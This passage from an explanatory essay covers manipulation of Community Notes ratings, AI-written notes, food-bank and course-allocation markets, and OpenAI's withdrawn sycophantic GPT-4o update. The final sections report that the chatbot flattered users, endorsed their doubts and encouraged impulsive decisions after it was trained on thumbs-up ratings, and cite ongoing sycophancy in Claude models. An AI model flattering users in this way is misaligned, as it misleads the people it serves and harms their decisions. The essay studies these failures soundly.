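Since raters choose which notes to rate, a group with a shared aim can concentrate on the ones it cares about. Selvam and colleagues used real ratings up to January 2025 to simulate groups that pretend to disagree in general and then agree on a chosen note. Such a group could push up to 10.7 per cent of notes with below-median scores over the threshold with fewer than ten ratings, but it could not do this to any note that raters had clearly rejected.

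These simulations cover only the central formula. X also looks for accounts that repeatedly rate together and checks whether a score depends on its most active raters. After this research, X began recomputing the score using only ratings it had requested from contributors, and it doesn't show the note if the two scores differ too much. A group now needs enough accounts that X will ask some of them, which makes an attack much harder. Selvam and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes, do not report how often real groups have tried this or how many the safeguards have stopped.

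Hiding a helpful note may be easier than promoting a bad one. Laprevotte describes simulations in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) in which a coordinated group of 5 to 20 per cent of raters could suppress the helpful notes it targeted.

Honest raters have a reason to misreport too. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) explains that people who rated a note helpful may face a penalty if it ends up with a very low score. Truong and colleagues describe a filter that removes raters who often disagree with the final decision. Both measures discourage careless and malicious rating, but they also reward guessing how others will rate. Someone who thinks an unpopular note is accurate does better by not rating it, which makes the consensus look broader than it is.

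### Notes that language models write

Since September 2025, X has allowed outside developers and its own team to submit Community Notes written by AI. People still rate all the notes, a division of labour that *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) had proposed. Miller and colleagues report that by September 2026 the AI writers had helped raise the number of notes shown per day by 86 per cent.

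Most of these come from X's own program, the Community Writer. In June 2026 it wrote 41 per cent of all proposed notes and 52 per cent of those that passed, while using only 22 per cent of the ratings. It saves raters' time by skipping posts unlikely to get a public note and deleting its own notes when early ratings are poor. Among posts with a public note, 42 per cent had proposals only from AI writers and 30 per cent only from humans, so each kind of writer covers posts that the other misses.

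Li and Bakker's independent field test (*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, 2026) found a less favourable pass rate, with 13 per cent of their AI writer's notes passing compared with 18 per cent of human notes. Raters rejected 1 per cent of the AI's notes outright, against 4 per cent of the human ones, and the average scores were nearly equal. The AI posted its notes later, so they received fewer ratings, which the formula penalises. Raters therefore seem to find AI notes about as helpful as human ones.

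Miller and colleagues measure the Community Writer's success by speed, views and ratings, which do not directly show whether its notes are as accurate as those written by people. X trained one of its models on what raters had found helpful. Such a model will learn to be accurate if raters reliably check sources, but it will also learn to use a confident tone or cite familiar sources if raters respond to those. Training on approval therefore makes the accuracy of notes depend more on raters' judgment than it did when people wrote all the notes.

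The Community Writer also predicts whether raters will like a draft and discards drafts that seem likely to fail. Raters never see the drafts it wrongly discards, just as the Habermas Machine could drop a statement that a member would have preferred. The Community Writer's mistakes matter less because anyone can write the missing note.

### Bidding for food with artificial money

Community Notes does not account for how much a note matters to each rater. Some older systems for allocating goods make participants reveal how much they value each item by spending a limited budget. The two described here, a food auction and a program for assigning courses, are market designs with rules that people wrote. Neither uses machine learning, but both have run on participants' reported preferences for years.

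Feeding America, a network of charities, distributes about 300 million pounds of donated food a year to more than 200 food banks. *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast, 2017) describes how the network replaced a queue in 2005 with an auction that Prendergast helped design. Under the old system, staff ranked food banks by need and offered each shipment to the one at the top of the list (Marketplace, *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food*, 2025). Staff knew roughly which food banks needed food most, but not which foods each one needed. One food bank's director told Prendergast that he had a warehouse full of potatoes and was sick of them (KRPS, *How Feeding America uses auctions to distribute donations to food banks*, 2025).

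Food banks now bid for truckloads twice a day with an artificial currency called shares, and the highest bid wins. Suppose two food banks have 100 shares each, and a load of potatoes and a load of cereal are up for auction. The first has plenty of potatoes, so it bids 90 for the cereal and nothing for the potatoes. The second is short of vegetables, so it bids 60 for the potatoes and 40 for the cereal. Each gets the load it wants more without having to describe its stock to anyone. Food banks also have a reason not to exaggerate their needs, because shares spent on one truckload are not available for the next.

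Shares also provide the common unit that votes lack, but only because the designers decided how many each food bank should have. The system returns spent shares to the food banks every day, gives more to those in poorer areas, and lets small food banks borrow. The designers therefore judge who deserves more when they set the formula for handing out shares, and each food bank decides through its bids how to use its allowance. This partly addressed directors' fear, reported in Works in Progress' *How market design can feed the poor*, that a market would favour the privileged.

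Prendergast, in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, found that when food banks could bid at auction, they chose very different food from what the old system had sent them. Much of the gain came from letting some take more food and others better food. The total supply also rose by about 100 million pounds around the time of the change. The Week's *What happens when America's Soviet-style food banks embrace free-market economics?* reports that 97 per cent of food banks won at least one load within half a year, so the auction shut out few of them.

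Food banks could have bid for the same food as before, so their different choices are good evidence that the old list had missed some of what they wanted. The rise in supply is weaker evidence, because donations may have grown for other reasons and no similar network kept the queue for comparison. The bids also express what managers want, and as in the Pittsburgh study, the people who eat the food take no part.

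### Students who misreport their own preferences

A food bank bids for one truckload at a time and soon learns from its mistakes, whereas a student whose school uses Course Match has to score the courses on a form in advance. The program gives students nearly equal budgets of artificial money and looks for prices at which each course has about enough seats for the students who would buy it. Each student receives the best timetable within her budget, according to the scores on her form.

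Budish and Kessler (2022), in *Can Market Participants Report Their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?*, tested this method before the Wharton School adopted it. Students filled in the form, then made a series of choices between two whole timetables. If a choice contradicted the form, the student had misreported her preferences in at least one of them. On average, students preferred their timetables from the new method to those from the school's existing points auction, and they envied one another's timetables less. Their reports were therefore accurate enough to make the change worthwhile, although misreporting noticeably reduced the benefit.

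Students found it harder to report how much they preferred one course to another than to rank the courses. Suppose a student scores finance 100, marketing 60, law 50 and ethics 5, and can afford either finance with ethics or marketing with law. The program adds up the scores and buys marketing and law, which total 110 against 105. If marketing is really worth only 45 to her and law 40, she ranked all four courses correctly but would have been happier with finance and ethics, by 105 to 85.

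A strategy-proof rule doesn't prevent this, because she couldn't report her preferences accurately and wasn't trying to deceive anyone. The experiment doesn't show exactly how many mistakes the form caused, because Budish and Kessler treat the choices between timetables as true preferences, and some of those choices may have been mistakes too. Their standard is reasonable, since comparing two complete timetables is easier than giving numbers to 25 courses. The experiment was also a laboratory exercise at one school with practice in bidding for courses.

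### Thumbs-up ratings and a flattering chatbot

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

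An extra signal can do this without anyone intending it. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings make up a tenth of the total, the candid answer wins by 0.77 to 0.54. If they make up half, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.65. The flattering answer overtakes the candid one when the ratings' weight passes about 43 per cent. Below that weight, the ratings do little visible harm, so a developer who tests them at a low weight could easily think them safe.

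The checks before release did not catch the problem. OpenAI had given the update to a small group of users and compared their reactions with those of other users, with good results. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users seemed to like it. The trial relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which are much the same kind of evidence as the new training signal, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well. Testing with new users can reveal that a model has learned the quirks of its training data, but not a flaw that those users share with the users who trained it. The final votes in the Democratic AI experiments have the same limitation.

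A chatbot that talks to one person at a time doesn't mediate exchanges, and nobody else loses coins or food when it flatters a user. The case still matters for mediating systems because designers propose to train them on the same signal, participants' approval of what they have just received. A facilitator that learned from such ratings might tell each member of a group that their position was the reasonable one, and earn high ratings without bringing the group closer to an agreement. The case also complicates the lesson from Twitter, where asking people for their opinion worked better than tracking what they clicked. A thumbs-up is an opinion too, but it rewarded the wrong thing because it records how a reply feels at the time, before the user can know whether the advice was good. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised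 to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI's account is the company's own early assessment, though an unusually frank one. OpenAI did not publish a comparison of models trained with and without the thumbs data, and it had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations. The ratings probably contributed to the flattery, but how much is unknown. The behaviour matches what Williams and Carroll had produced in simulation, where training on approval was the only plausible cause.

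OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and says it will block a release over such behaviour even when users' ratings are good. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its Claude models were still sycophantic in 38 per cent of conversations about spirituality and 25 per cent of those about relationships, according to a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog. In both areas, a user who wants reassurance has few facts to check the answer against.
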